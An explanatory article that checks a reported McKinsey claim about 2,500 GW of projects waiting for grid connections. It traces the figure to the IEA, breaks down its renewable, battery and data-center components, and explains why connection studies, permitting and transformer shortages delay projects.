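# McKinsey's claim that grid constraints are blocking 2,500 GW of power worldwide

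## What did McKinsey say, and what do its numbers measure?

An electricity grid is the network of lines, cables and transformers that carries power from power plants to homes and businesses. Developers need permission from the company that runs the grid to connect a solar farm or a large data center. Engineers and regulators call the list of projects awaiting permission a connection queue, and in much of the world it has grown very long. The queue now includes data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, as well as wind farms, solar farms and batteries.

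On 22 October 2026, newspapers in Spain and Portugal reported a warning from the management consultancy McKinsey & Company that grids are failing to keep pace with AI. The main figures were more than 2,500 gigawatts (GW) of projects waiting for a grid connection worldwide and a projection that data centers will use 14% of US electricity by 2030.

Power stations, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity, and transmission lines carry it over long distances. These lines run at very high voltage because this reduces the current needed to move the same power, so less energy is lost as heat. At substations, transformers lower the voltage and switches let operators isolate a faulty line. Distribution lines then carry the electricity the last few kilometers to ordinary customers. A very large user, such as a big data center or a steelworks, often connects directly to the transmission network.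 Every line and transformer can carry only so much power before it overheats, and supply across the whole network has to match use from second to second.

Queues exist because of those limits. When a developer applies to connect, the grid operator's engineers model what would happen to the surrounding lines if the new project ran at full output or full draw. They work out which equipment needs reinforcing, and the operator then offers the developer a connection date, usually with a bill. The project stays in the queue until it connects, its developer gives up, or the operator removes it.

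### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. It measures the rate at which a plant can produce electricity or a building can use it, much as liters per minute measure the flow from a tap. Amounts of electricity are measured in units such as the terawatt-hour (TWh), which is the amount produced or used at 1 GW over 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine running at 1 GW all year would produce or use 8.76 TWh.

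Few machines run at full capacity all year. A 1 GW solar farm in a sunny region might average about 20% of its capacity over a year, including nights and cloudy days. It would produce 20% of the 8.76 TWh possible at full capacity, or about 1.75 TWh. A data center that can draw 1 GW might average 80% of that, since its computers work through the night, and would use about 7 TWh. Although the two projects have the same capacity, it would take four such solar farms to match the data center's annual consumption, and the data center would still need another supply after dark.

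A 1 GW battery, by contrast, can deliver 1 GW for a few hours before it needs recharging, and it gives back slightly less electricity than it took in. If the developers of all three projects apply to connect, the queue grows by 3 GW.

### What the newspapers reported

The fullest account of McKinsey's claims is in *Redes elétricas tornam-se o principal travão à expansão da IA, alerta McKinsey* (Alves, 2026), an article in the Portuguese business newspaper Jornal Económico. It reports McKinsey's claim that more than 2,500 GW of energy projects, storage and large consumers are waiting to connect to grids worldwide. In McKinsey's projections, US electricity demand from AI infrastructure would rise from about 30 GW in 2025 to more than 90 GW in 2030, and data centers could make up 14% of total US electricity demand in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. McKinsey's explanation for the grid constraints,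 according to Alves, is that in many markets companies can build data centers faster than anyone can build the lines, substations and transformers to supply them.

A few hours earlier, the Spanish news site El Español had published a blunter version, *La red eléctrica no avanza al ritmo de la IA* (2026). In the headline, the grid is blocking "2,500 GW of energy" worldwide (in translation), and according to the summary beneath it, AI data centers will use 14% of US electricity. The Portuguese version has "could" instead of "will", and "data centers" instead of "AI data centers". The second difference matters more, because data centers also host websites, company databases, video and much other computing unrelated to AI.

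Alves described the McKinsey report as released that same Thursday, but McKinsey's web page dates it 15 September 2026, more than five weeks earlier. The Jornal Económico article quotes Benjamim Vieira, a senior partner at McKinsey, from a press release, so the most likely explanation is that the firm promoted the report to the Iberian press in October and the newspapers mistook the date of the promotion for the publication date.

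### A ranking of technologies

*McKinsey Technology Trends Outlook 2026* (Chui, Roberts and Catlin, 2026) is a 143-page annual survey of technology for company executives. It covers 14 trends, including energy, agentic software development (AI systems that write programs with little supervision), quantum technologies, space and the life sciences.

To compare fields so unlike each other, Chui and colleagues collected six measures of activity for each trend:

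- search engine queries, from Google Trends
- news articles, from the press database Factiva
- patents, from Google Patents
- research publications, from The Lens, a database of scholarly work
- equity investment, from PitchBook, which tracks deals in private and public companies
- job postings, from a data platform of McKinsey's own that draws mainly on English-speaking countries

The McKinsey team searched for keywords linked to each trend, screened out false matches, and scaled the resulting counts from zero to one relative to the other trends. They combined patents and research into an "innovation" score, and news and searches into an "interest" score, which they conceded deliberate publicity can inflate. Another score, based on interviews with experts, measures how far companies have adopted each technology, from one (frontier innovation) to five (fully scaled).

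This is a sensible way to find out what investors, researchers and journalists are busy with, but it can't count the projects waiting for a grid connection or forecast how much electricity a country will use. Those figures have to come from other research, so their reliability has almost nothing to do with the ranking. McKinsey does publish more relevant work. *Powering AI*, its article on whether the industry risks building too many data centers, examines US grid capacity state by state and projects supply and demand to 2035. The October newspaper stories, however, were about the trends survey.

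One energy figure does come from the survey's own method. According to Alves, energy and sustainability technologies attracted more than $194 billion in 2025, the most of any of the 14 trends. Chui and colleagues were a little more careful on their web page, where they wrote "nearly $200 billion" and "among the highest". The figure counts only equity investment, meaning venture capital, mergers and acquisitions, private equity deals including buyouts, and stock market flotations. It excludes what companies spend from their own budgets on buildings, equipment and running costs.

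The $194 billion therefore includes the price a private equity fund pays for an existing wind power company, although no new turbine goes up. A utility's spending on a substation isn't counted if the money comes from its revenues, even if a data center in the queue is waiting for that substation. Grid investment is a separate and larger quantity. *Electricity 2026* (2026), the yearly electricity report of the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, puts it at about $400 billion a year worldwide and estimates that it must rise by roughly half by 2030 to meet demand. The $194 billion is decent evidence that investors find energy companies attractive, but it doesn't measure how fast the grid is growing.

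### The American figures

The rise from 30 to 90 GW probably comes from McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, which gives the same numbers for the same two years. The article is about "hyperscalers", the very large cloud companies that own or lease much of the world's data center space. Its numbers describe the power capacity of all US data centers, with AI as the main driver of growth among several. The Portuguese account presents all of it as demand from AI infrastructure, which blurs the same distinction as El Español's 14% figure.

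Alves also changed the comparison with California. McKinsey said 90 GW was larger than the state's entire power demand, while Alves called it a volume comparable to California's present electricity consumption. Power demand is a rate, so it can be compared directly with a capacity in gigawatts, but consumption is an amount, so comparing it with 90 GW of data centers requires an assumption about how hard they will run. They would use 788 TWh a year at full draw, or about 630 TWh at the 80% average from the earlier example.

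The rounded figures also make growth look slightly faster than the approximately 22% a year that McKinsey gave. That rate multiplies capacity by 2.7 over five years, whereas going from exactly 30 GW to exactly 90 GW would triple it. McKinsey wrote "or more" with both figures, so they don't contradict the rate, but a starting point nearer 33 GW fits it better.

The 14% is presumably a share of the electricity used in a year, measured in terawatt-hours, because that is what a share of a country's total electricity demand usually means. This matters because grid engineers plan for the busiest hour of the year. Data centers draw power fairly steadily while other customers' use jumps on a hot afternoon, so an industry that uses 14% of a year's electricity would normally account for less than 14% of the peak.

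The starting years differ too. Alves said the rise from 3% to 14% happens over "the same period" as the rise from 30 to 90 GW, but the percentages start in 2022 and the gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so only the percentages cover the whole generative AI boom. A reader who took the two periods to be the same would think the data centers' share was forecast to almost quintuple in five years rather than eight. Whether 14% is a good forecast depends on estimates that other researchers have made in much more detail.

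### Where the 2,500 GW comes from

The worldwide figure predates the McKinsey report. In the grids chapter of *Electricity 2026*, the IEA wrote that over 2,500 GW of "renewable, large-load and storage projects" were stalled in queues worldwide. The trade magazine Batteries International gives the publication date as 6 February 2026. The accompanying press release, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (IEA, 2026), has nearly the same sentence, with data centers as its example of a large load. Polity (2026), a South African news site, reported the number on the day of publication.

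McKinsey almost certainly took the figure that reached Iberian readers in October from the IEA. Both figures are given as "more than" 2,500 GW and cover the same three kinds of project. The IEA's figure had been public for more than eight months by then, and the main components that Batteries International reported described the queues as they stood in 2025. McKinsey was therefore repeating an existing estimate, not providing a new, independent one.

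The claim became less precise as it was repeated. The IEA wrote of renewable projects, which excludes gas and nuclear plants. Alves wrote of energy projects, which would include them. El Español's headline strayed furthest, since "2,500 GW of energy" uses a unit of power for energy and is wrong in other ways too.

Even if every project in the queue were a power plant, 2,500 GW would be a poor measure of how much electricity the world is going without, because annual output also depends on how much the plants run. At full capacity all year, they would generate 21,900 TWh. If they were solar farms averaging 20% of capacity, they would generate 4,380 TWh.

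The 2,500 GW total combines projects that produce electricity, store it and consume it. Most of it is renewable projects and most of the rest is batteries, but any data centers in the count would add demand. Connecting every project would add a lot of supply, but also new users competing for it, so the total overstates how much supply the grid is holding back.

El Español's word "blocks" suggests that the plants are ready and only the grid holds them back. That may be true of some queued projects, but others exist only as plans. Even if their turn came tomorrow, their developers might still have to find the money, finish the permits and spend a year or more on construction. The IEA's analysts used similar language, describing projects as "stalled" and, elsewhere in the chapter, "stuck" in queues. Alves chose the plainest wording of the three, *à espera de ligação*, or waiting for a connection.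 This is as much as a queue can show, because an operator's list records who has asked to connect, not what each project would do if approved.

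## What is in the 2,500 GW?

*Electricity 2026* gives the 2,500 GW total in its grids chapter without showing how it was calculated. Three pages later, the IEA gives figures for three kinds of queued project: at least 1,700 GW of renewables, more than 600 GW of batteries and at least 150 GW of data centers. These add up to 2,450 GW, and because all three are minimums, "over 2,500" is a fair description of the sum. The IEA doesn't say it added these figures to get the total, but it almost certainly did.

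Subtracting the renewables and batteries from 2,500 GW leaves about 200 GW for large loads of every kind, which is enough to include the 150 GW of data centers. The other 50 GW or so could be factories and electric vehicle charging stations, which the IEA mentions as waiting in the queues but doesn't quantify, or it could just be the result of rounding.

By capacity, then, the total is about two-thirds renewables, a quarter batteries and 6% data centers.

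### Which projects the IEA counted

What counts toward the 2,500 GW depends largely on how the IEA defines "advanced stages". In a footnote, it says the term covers projects that are either late in the connection process or under review, and excludes those that are at an early stage or unlikely to materialize. Late-stage projects are those that are highly likely to be completed. The IEA doesn't explain "under review", but it probably means that the grid operator is still studying the application.

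The renewable figure comes from a mid-2025 survey of queues for the IEA's annual report on the sector, *Renewables 2025* (2025). The survey found about 600 GW at a late stage, about 1,100 GW under review, and another 1,100 GW that was early or unlikely. The 1,700 GW includes only the first two groups. So for nearly two-thirds of that 1,700 GW, the operator has probably not finished working out whether and how the project can connect.

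The 2,500 GW figure is too high as a count of power plants held up only by the grid, because many projects under review still need more than a connection. The closest measure of that in the data is late-stage renewables, which come to less than a quarter of the 2,500 GW. The figure also falls far short of everything developers have asked for, since adding early-stage renewables alone would take it past 3,600 GW.

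The battery figure is less clear. *Electricity 2026* presents it in a chart of capacity "in advanced stages". Four months earlier, *Renewables 2025* gave the same figure, "over 600 GW", for standalone batteries awaiting connection, without the word "advanced" and beside a chart that included early-stage and unlikely projects. The IEA's analysts may have filtered the data again and reached a similar number. If they only changed the label, the total includes some batteries at stages the IEA excluded for solar farms. *Renewables 2025* also lists another 125 GW of hybrid projects, in which a battery shares a site with a power plant, and the IEA doesn't explain whether the 2,500 GW includes any of this capacity.

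German figures show how much the choice of project stage can affect the total. In 2024 alone, network operators in Germany received 9,710 requests to connect batteries, with a combined capacity of about 400 GW, equal to two-thirds of the world's battery queue. But the scale on the IEA's chart of late-stage battery projects, which includes Germany, stops at 90 GW, so at least three-quarters of the requested capacity can't have been classed as late-stage.

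The filter removes even more for data centers. In Brazil, developers had requested more than 26 GW of data center connections by November 2025, but the government's Energy Research Office found only 6 GW of this under review or at a late stage. Data center requests in Australia came to 44 GW. In the United States, the IEA charted the requests received by nine utilities on a scale that runs to 200 GW for a single company. This suggests that at least one utility has received requests for about as many gigawatts of data centers as the 2,500 GW could include worldwide. The 2,500 GW therefore can't include every data center request, and it doesn't show how much power AI companies have asked for.

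### Thirteen countries and no China

The IEA describes the total as worldwide, but its notes to the renewable survey list sources for only 13 countries: the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, the United Kingdom, Spain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India and Australia. The list includes no country in Africa, the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

The quality of the data varies too. For the United States, the IEA combined the queues of seven regional grid operators with those of more than two dozen utilities. For Japan, it used data from ten regional network companies. For India, it had no queue data, so it estimated the figure from official plans for new transmission lines. The solar figures also mix ratings based on the direct current that panels can produce with ratings based on the alternating current that reaches the grid after conversion. According to *Renewables 2025*, the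 two ratings of the same plant can differ by up to 40%, which is a good reason not to treat the total as accurate to the nearest hundred gigawatts.

The largest gap in the IEA's queue survey is the absence of China, which the IEA expects to account for nearly 60% of the world's growth in renewable capacity to 2030. *Global wind and solar 2025*, by Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks individual energy projects, lists more than 1,500 GW of prospective wind farms and large solar farms in China, against 401 GW in Brazil, 368 GW in Australia, 234 GW in India, 226 GW in the United States and 165 GW in Spain. Lempriere (2026), in *G7 ‘falling behind’ China*, gives the group's world total as 4,900 GW, which puts China's share at almost a third. These figures include projects under construction or planned, whether or not anyone has applied to connect them, so China's 1,500 GW can't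 simply be added to the IEA's queue.

China's grid also has bottlenecks, but they are easier to see after a plant has opened. Operators there sometimes order wind and solar farms to produce less than they could because the network can't take their output, a practice called curtailment. In 2024 China lost 4.1% of its potential wind generation and 3.2% of its solar this way, and both rates were above 5% in 2025, according to preliminary figures. The IEA found higher rates in 2024 in the United Kingdom (8.5% of onshore wind) and Chile (15% of wind and solar). The 2,500 GW includes none of this curtailed power, although grids are blocking it from plants that already exist.

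Among the countries surveyed, the United States and Spain have the most renewable capacity at an advanced stage. Japan, Italy and Brazil come next on the IEA's chart of advanced-stage solar and wind projects. The equivalent chart for batteries begins with the United States, Italy, Germany and Japan.

Advanced-stage renewable capacity in the two leaders has fallen since the previous survey, by 23% in the United States and 18% in Spain. In the United States, the federal energy regulator has been making grid operators clear out their queues, and policy uncertainty has slowed development. Nearly 10 GW of offshore wind left the queue in one part of the country after an executive order halted offshore wind development. Spain's queue fell partly because many solar and wind farms connected to the grid in 2024.

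The United States ranks first in the IEA's queue but only fifth on Global Energy Monitor's list of planned projects. One likely reason is that developers can file several applications for one project, and the queue includes them all.

### The 2023 count

The IEA published an earlier worldwide figure in 2023. *Modern, smart and expanded grids are essential for successful energy transitions* reported that at least 3,000 GW of renewable projects were waiting for a grid connection, 1,500 GW of them in advanced stages. The accompanying press release, *Lack of ambition and attention risks making electricity grids the weak link*, mentioned only the 1,500 GW.

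The IEA changed what it was counting, so the 2,500 GW figure from 2026 can't be compared with the 1,500 GW figure from 2023 or with the earlier figure of 3,000 GW. The differences don't show that the queue has grown by two-thirds or that it has shrunk.

| Part of the queue | 2023 count | 2025 count |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables, advanced stages | 1,500 GW | 1,700 GW |
| Renewables, early or unlikely | about 1,500 GW | about 1,100 GW |
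| Batteries | not included | more than 600 GW |
| Data centers, advanced stages | not included | at least 150 GW |

The 2,500 GW total is the sum of every row in the 2025 column except early-stage renewables. Most of the apparent growth since 2023 therefore comes from adding batteries and data centers to the count.

Only the first row allows a fair comparison. *Electricity grids*, by the renewable energy policy network REN21, describes the 1,500 GW as projects in late stages or under review, which is how the IEA defined "advanced" again in 2026. The countries may differ, though. In 2023 the IEA had queue data for countries with half of the world's wind and solar capacity, and these were not necessarily the 13 it surveyed in 2025. India's estimate or a change in coverage could easily account for an extra 200 GW. The IEA describes advanced-stage capacity as "stable" since it began tracking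 queues in 2023, which seems right.

Early-stage renewable capacity, meanwhile, has been falling, by nearly 15% in the latest year. It fell 71% in Brazil and 36% in the United States, partly because operators and regulators have been removing weak applications. Much more may be removed. The United Kingdom alone aims to remove 750 GW from its queue, more than all the late-stage renewable capacity in the survey.

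By the IEA's own figures, the full queue for renewables fell from at least 3,000 GW to about 2,800 GW, yet the IEA opens the grids chapter of *Electricity 2026* by writing that connection queues have reached record levels worldwide. If the world total is at a record, batteries and large loads must be responsible. The IEA has published no earlier worldwide count of either on the same basis, so its figures can't settle whether the total is a record.

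### How big is it?

The advanced-stage queue is equal to about a third of the renewable capacity that existed worldwide at the start of the IEA's 2025–2030 forecast period. The IEA's *Renewable electricity*, the web version of a chapter in *Renewables 2025*, forecasts that the world will add almost 4,600 GW of renewable capacity over that period and reach 9,530 GW, which implies a starting point of a little over 4,900 GW.

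The IEA says 4,600 GW is roughly the combined generating capacity of China, the European Union and Japan, counting power plants of every type, but it does not give a world total. The 2,500 GW would be a little over half of that combined capacity, although about 750 GW of the 2,500 GW would not be generating capacity.

Yearly construction gives a better sense of the delay. The world added nearly 685 GW of renewables in 2024, and the IEA expected more than 750 GW in 2025. *Grid bottlenecks keeping 1700GW of renewables ‘in the queue’* (Ross, 2025) reports that the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, compared the 2025 figure with the 1,700 GW at a press conference in October 2025. At that rate, the queue holds a little over two years of construction, which sounds manageable.

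But the comparison mixes a construction figure that includes China with a queue that doesn't. If China accounts for about 60% of new capacity, the rest of the world is adding around 300 GW a year, and the queue equals five to six years of those additions. The number of years is probably higher for the 13 surveyed countries, because the 300 GW also includes plants elsewhere and rooftop panels, which mostly don't go through the same national queues as large solar farms.

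The same problem affects the trend. In 2023 the IEA said the 1,500 GW was five times the solar and wind capacity added in 2022. By 2025 the ratio had fallen by more than half, although the queue hadn't shrunk, because the world was building so much faster. New capacity in countries outside the survey can lower the ratio even if none of the projects in the queue are connected.

The queued batteries would take longer to build. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* puts new battery storage at roughly 110 GW in 2025, so the 600 GW in the queue would take more than five years at that pace. The construction figure again includes China, which is probably missing from much of the queue.

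### From capacity to electricity

These comparisons don't show how much electricity the queued projects would produce. At full output all year, 1,700 GW of renewables would generate 14,892 TWh, but actual generation would depend on how far below full output the plants run on average.

A cautious estimate can be based on the IEA's forecast that renewable generation will rise from 9,900 TWh in 2024 to 16,200 TWh in 2030. About 4,600 GW of new plants would supply the extra 6,300 TWh, which is 1.37 TWh a year for each gigawatt, or about 16% of full output. The figure is low partly because nearly 80% of the new capacity is solar, much of it on rooftops, and partly because plants that open during 2030 won't run for the whole of that year. The queue contains large solar farms and wind farms, which usually generate more per gigawatt, so the table also includes higher cases of 20% for solar farms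 and 35% for wind farms.

| Assumption about the 1,700 GW | Average output | Electricity per year | Share of world generation in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same yield as in the IEA's forecast to 2030 | 16% | 2,300 TWh | 8% |
| All solar farms | 20% | 3,000 TWh | 10% |
| Half solar farms, half wind farms | 27.5% | 4,100 TWh | 13% |

The last column uses a total of about 31,000 TWh for the world's electricity in 2024. That total is the 9,900 TWh supplied by renewables divided by their 32% share.

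Connecting the whole advanced-stage queue would add between 2,300 and 4,100 TWh of electricity a year. The IEA expects renewable output to grow by about 1,000 TWh annually to 2030, so that is two to four years of growth. The late-stage projects alone would produce between 800 and 1,400 TWh a year. By comparison, 2,500 GW of power plants running at full output all year would generate 21,900 TWh, about 70% of the world's electricity.

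Batteries add nothing to the annual total. The German requests from 2024 were for batteries with 400 GW of power and 661 gigawatt-hours of storage, enough to run for about an hour and 40 minutes at full power on average. If the 600 GW of batteries in the world's queues had the same ratio of storage to power, they could hold about 1 TWh. Charging and emptying them once a day would move about 360 TWh a year from hours with spare electricity to hours when it is needed.

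At the 80% average used earlier, the 150 GW of queued data centers would consume about 1,050 TWh a year. That is between a quarter and a little under half of what the queued renewables would produce, though the data centers make up only 6% of the 2,500 GW.

Connecting everything would therefore leave other customers with an extra 1,300 to 3,000 TWh a year, before battery losses. That supply wouldn't always be available when people needed it. After sunset the data centers would still draw 120 GW. The batteries could deliver five times that much power, but they would store only 1 TWh, enough to run the data centers for about eight hours if the batteries were full at dusk and on the same grid.

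## Why does a grid connection take years?

Engineers are probably still studying nearly two-thirds of the renewable capacity in the IEA's 2,500 GW. To get connected, developers also have to settle who pays for upgrades, get permits, order equipment that can take years to arrive, and in some cases wait for a new power line.

### A power plant's route

Suppose a company wants to build a solar farm of 150 megawatts (MW), or 0.15 GW, in the United States. It picks a site and a nearby point where the plant could connect to the network, then sends the grid operator an application describing the plant's size, location and electrical equipment. Under federal rules adopted in 2023, the company must also pay a deposit and show that it owns, leases or otherwise holds rights to at least 90% of the land. Requirements differ elsewhere. In Germany, the transmission operator Amprion charges a €50,000 processing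 fee, according to the IEA.

The operator's engineers then study the request and produce a list of upgrades with a cost estimate. The developer normally pays for equipment that serves only its own plant, such as the line to the nearest substation. It is harder to decide who should pay for upgrades deeper in the network, because they often help several projects and sometimes existing customers. Some countries charge the projects that make the upgrades necessary, while others spread the cost over everyone's network charges.

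If the developer accepts the bill, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, which the plant needs before it can connect. The developer also needs agreements with landowners, land-use permits, a buyer for the power, equipment suppliers and lenders, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned US utilities. Several of these depend on each other. A bank may refuse to lend until it knows the connection cost, and if the planning authority makes the developer change the site, the engineers may have to study the design again.

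The developer then builds the solar farm while the grid company builds or reinforces its substations and lines. Before the plant can sell power, engineers check the meters, controls and protective switches, connect the plant, and raise its output in steps.

### What the studies test

Overhead lines have power limits partly because they sag closer to the trees and roads below as they heat up. Engineers check these limits with all equipment working, then again with each line, transformer or power station out of service in turn. The network has to pass every check, since a storm can take out a line without warning. Engineers call this the N-1 rule because a system of N elements must still work with one missing.

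In an invented example, wind farms with a combined output of 450 MW send their power to a city over two lines that can each carry 500 MW. The developer of a 150 MW solar farm applies to connect to the same lines.

| Plants in the valley | Both lines working | One line lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farms (450 MW) | 225 MW on each line | 450 MW on the other line, 90% of its limit |
| Wind farms and solar farm (600 MW) | 300 MW on each line | 600 MW on the other line, 120% of its limit |

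On a normal day, the lines have 400 MW to spare even with the solar farm at full output. But when one line fails, the other has to carry 20% more than its limit. If nobody reduced the output in time, the second line would overheat, automatic switches would disconnect it, and the valley would lose its link to the city. The solar farm therefore fails the test, though a 50 MW farm would have passed.

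Real networks have many more paths, and power divides among all of them according to their electrical properties. A new plant can overload a line far away, so engineers need a model of the whole region.

They also check how the new connection would affect voltage. A large data center tends to pull down the voltage around it, while a solar farm at the end of a long rural line tends to push it up. Equipment works properly only within a narrow voltage range, so the operator may have to install devices that hold the voltage steady.

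Engineers also study what happens during faults. When a line touches the ground or another line, a current many times larger than normal flows toward the fault, and circuit breakers have to interrupt it. If the breakers at a substation can interrupt 40,000 amperes and a fault there would already draw 38,000, the utility would have to replace them to connect a new gas plant that adds 3,000. Solar farms and batteries add much less, but engineers have to check that they stay connected when the voltage dips briefly. They have to check this for data centers too, because if a 1 GW site switches to its backup supply after a distant fault, the grid suddenly has 1 GW too much generation.

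Computers can run these simulations quickly, even with thousands of possible failures to test in different seasons and at different times of day. Preparing the models, correcting developers' data and designing the upgrades take much longer. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has automated part of one study and cut it from months to days, according to the IEA. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from manual work.

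### When another project withdraws

The engineers propose a third line like the other two, costing $60 million, so that the 150 MW solar farm can connect. A second developer then applies to build a 100 MW solar farm in the same valley. The engineers study it assuming that the first farm and its line will go ahead. Losing one of three lines would leave 1,000 MW of capacity for 700 MW of generation, so the second farm passes, and its developer owes nothing for the new line.

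Then the first developer gives up, leaving nobody to pay for the third line. If one of the two existing lines failed, the wind farms and the second solar farm would put 550 MW on the other, which can carry only 500 MW. The engineers have to redo the study, and the second developer, who had expected to pay nothing, now faces a bill of $60 million, or $600,000 per megawatt.

Many operators study projects in groups and divide the cost among them, so a withdrawal still raises the cost for the remaining projects, but by less. If the two solar farms had split the cost of the line in proportion to their size, the second would have owed $24 million, and the withdrawal would have raised that to $60 million. Its developer might well withdraw too, and the engineers would then have to restudy the next projects in line.

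The IEA reports that withdrawals from US queues are especially common when a new study changes the required upgrades or the connection date. A project can leave without affecting others if none of them relied on its upgrades, but developers withdrew more than 750 GW of US requests in 2025 alone, so engineers must have redone a lot of work.

### A data center's route

A data center developer follows much the same steps, but in the United States it usually applies to the local utility, and the rules vary more from place to place. ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, asks for a refundable deposit of $1 million with any data center request of 50 MW or more.

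The engineers run similar tests with the power flowing toward the new customer. They or the regional planners must also check that there will be enough generation in the busiest hour of the year. The results depend heavily on location. In the example valley, a 150 MW data center would pass the line test, because on windy days it would use power that the lines otherwise have to carry out, and on still days a single line could bring in all it needs. In a city that already draws 450 MW through two such lines at its peak, the same data center would fail, as the solar farm did.

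The contract then has to cover the risk that the data center never opens. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh says utilities are asking data center developers for more money so that the utilities aren't left with the cost of unused equipment. The developer also needs local permits for the buildings, and often for a new substation. Once the substation is ready, the utility may supply power in stages as the data center fills with computers.

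A data center's buildings may be finished before the grid work. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that some data centers may have to wait years for full service or accept provisional connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain.

### How long projects wait

The most detailed figures are for US power plants and batteries. The American Public Power Association reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federally funded research center, found a median time in 2025 of well over three years from application to contract and more than five years from application to operation. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association that campaigns for faster connections, gives the median time in the queue as 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

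The median time to operation covers only plants that were eventually built, in regions with available data, and it includes time their developers spent on financing and construction. It also lags current conditions, because a plant that opened in 2025 after five years in the process applied in about 2020. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from a company that tracks US queues, reports that timelines sped up in the first half of 2026.

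According to the IEA, the California utility PG&E's connection timelines for large loads were 18 to 22 months. A newer rule cuts this to around two to five months for applicants that pay upfront for the necessary transmission work. Major transmission lines take longer than five months to build, so these figures probably exclude the construction of large upgrades. If so, much of the original wait was spent on studies and settling who would pay.

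In Ireland, the transmission operator EirGrid has restricted data center connections in the greater Dublin area since 2021 because the network there is congested. A restriction like this can leave developers with no connection date at all, rather than a distant one. By contrast, the IEA reports that China cut connection times for large loads by more than 40% with a policy that simplified the process.

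### Studies, permits and the time it takes to build a line

One cause of delay is the number of studies. Seel (2025) points out in *Queued Up* that the US process dates from 2003 and suited a system with fewer, larger power plants. A 1 GW coal plant needed one application, while the same capacity in 150 MW solar farms needs about seven. Around 10,300 projects were seeking a connection at the end of 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's longer report, also called *Queued Up* (2025).

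After the studies are finished, the upgrades still have to be built. The IEA says planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years, compared with 1 to 5 years for solar and wind projects and 1 to 3 years for data centers. Burke said companies typically ask for power within two years.

Some connections require a smaller upgrade than a new line. The IEA estimates that fitting higher-capacity wires to an existing line takes three to four years, raising a line's voltage takes four to seven, and building a new high-voltage line takes at least seven. A developer whose project needs only a new substation may wait far less time than a neighbor whose project would overload a distant line.

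IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) identifies permitting as the primary cause of delays in transmission projects, particularly in advanced economies. A solar farm occupies one site, but a long line crosses many properties and often several local authorities' areas. People along the route have good reason to object, because they live near the towers while most of the power goes elsewhere. If one authority refuses permission, the grid company may have to find another route and repeat the environmental surveys and landowner negotiations. The IEA's 2026 annual investment report, as quoted by the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, again named slow permitting as a limit on the speed of grid expansion.

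### Transformers and switchgear

A project that has its permits still needs equipment. A solar farm connecting to the transmission network needs a step-up transformer to raise its output to the line's voltage, and a data center needs transformers to bring the voltage down. Both need switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control the flow of power and cut it off during a fault.

Waiting times for equipment depend on its size, the country and the date. The IEA's 2025 report drew on a survey of leading companies. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, gives US averages for the second quarter of 2025 from the research firm Wood Mackenzie. The most recent figures are in Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, published in May 2026, and in a trade-press account of Rystad's findings, Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*.

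| Equipment | Waiting time | Market and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | up to 4 years | worldwide, 2025 report | IEA |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average | United States, mid-2025 | Boucher and colleagues |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | 143 weeks on average | United States, mid-2025 | Boucher and colleagues |
| Largest power transformers | more than 2 years, in some cases 3 to 6 | Europe and North America, 2026 | Power Peak Digest |
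| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | United States, mid-2025 | Boucher and colleagues |
| Standard medium-voltage switchgear | 24 to 32 weeks | 2026 | Power Peak Digest |
| Cables | 2 to 3 years | worldwide, 2025 report | IEA |
| Direct current cables | more than 5 years | worldwide, 2025 report | IEA |

Before the shortage, US buyers waited about six months for a transformer, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Manufacturers usually design large units to order, which makes it hard to speed up production. Delivery is also slow. Large power transformers often weigh 100 to 400 tons, and some need one of only about ten suitable US railcars, according to Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

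Demand for transformers has grown faster than factories can supply them. Between 2019 and 2025, US demand rose 274% for step-up transformers and 116% for substation transformers, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in pv magazine (2026). Boucher and colleagues attribute the larger increase to renewables, since each new solar or wind project needs its own step-up transformer. Utilities are also replacing old equipment, and more than half of the distribution transformers in service in the United States are over 33 years old.

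Grid equipment has also become more expensive. The IEA's survey found that power transformers cost about 75% more than in 2019 after inflation, and that cable prices had nearly doubled. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* puts the price of a step-up transformer big enough for a plant of roughly 200 MW at $1.9 million in 2019 and almost $3 million in 2024. Switchgear prices have risen 45 to 50% since 2020, according to Power Peak Digest.

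For most developers, waiting for a transformer is worse than paying more for it. A 200 MW solar farm costs about $200 million, so an extra $1 million for the transformer adds about half a percent to the cost. If the transformer arrives a year late, the solar farm earns nothing for a year.

The delay caused by a long wait for equipment depends on when the developer orders. If studies take three years and the developer orders a transformer only after getting the contract, a two-and-a-half-year wait for delivery brings the total to at least five and a half years. Ordering earlier saves time, but the developer then risks owning an expensive transformer for a project that never gets connected. Boucher and colleagues report that developers have to book factory slots further and further ahead.

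### Is the equipment shortage ending?

McKinsey's *Charging ahead*, an article on the electrical equipment market, reports that the wait for medium-voltage transformers fell from 18–24 months in 2023 to 14–16 months in 2024, while the wait for medium-voltage switchgear rose slightly, to 12–13 months. By May 2026, Rystad had found that lead times and prices had largely stopped rising, although both remained well above pre-2020 levels. Transformer and switchgear prices rose only 1 to 3% in 2025, less than general inflation.

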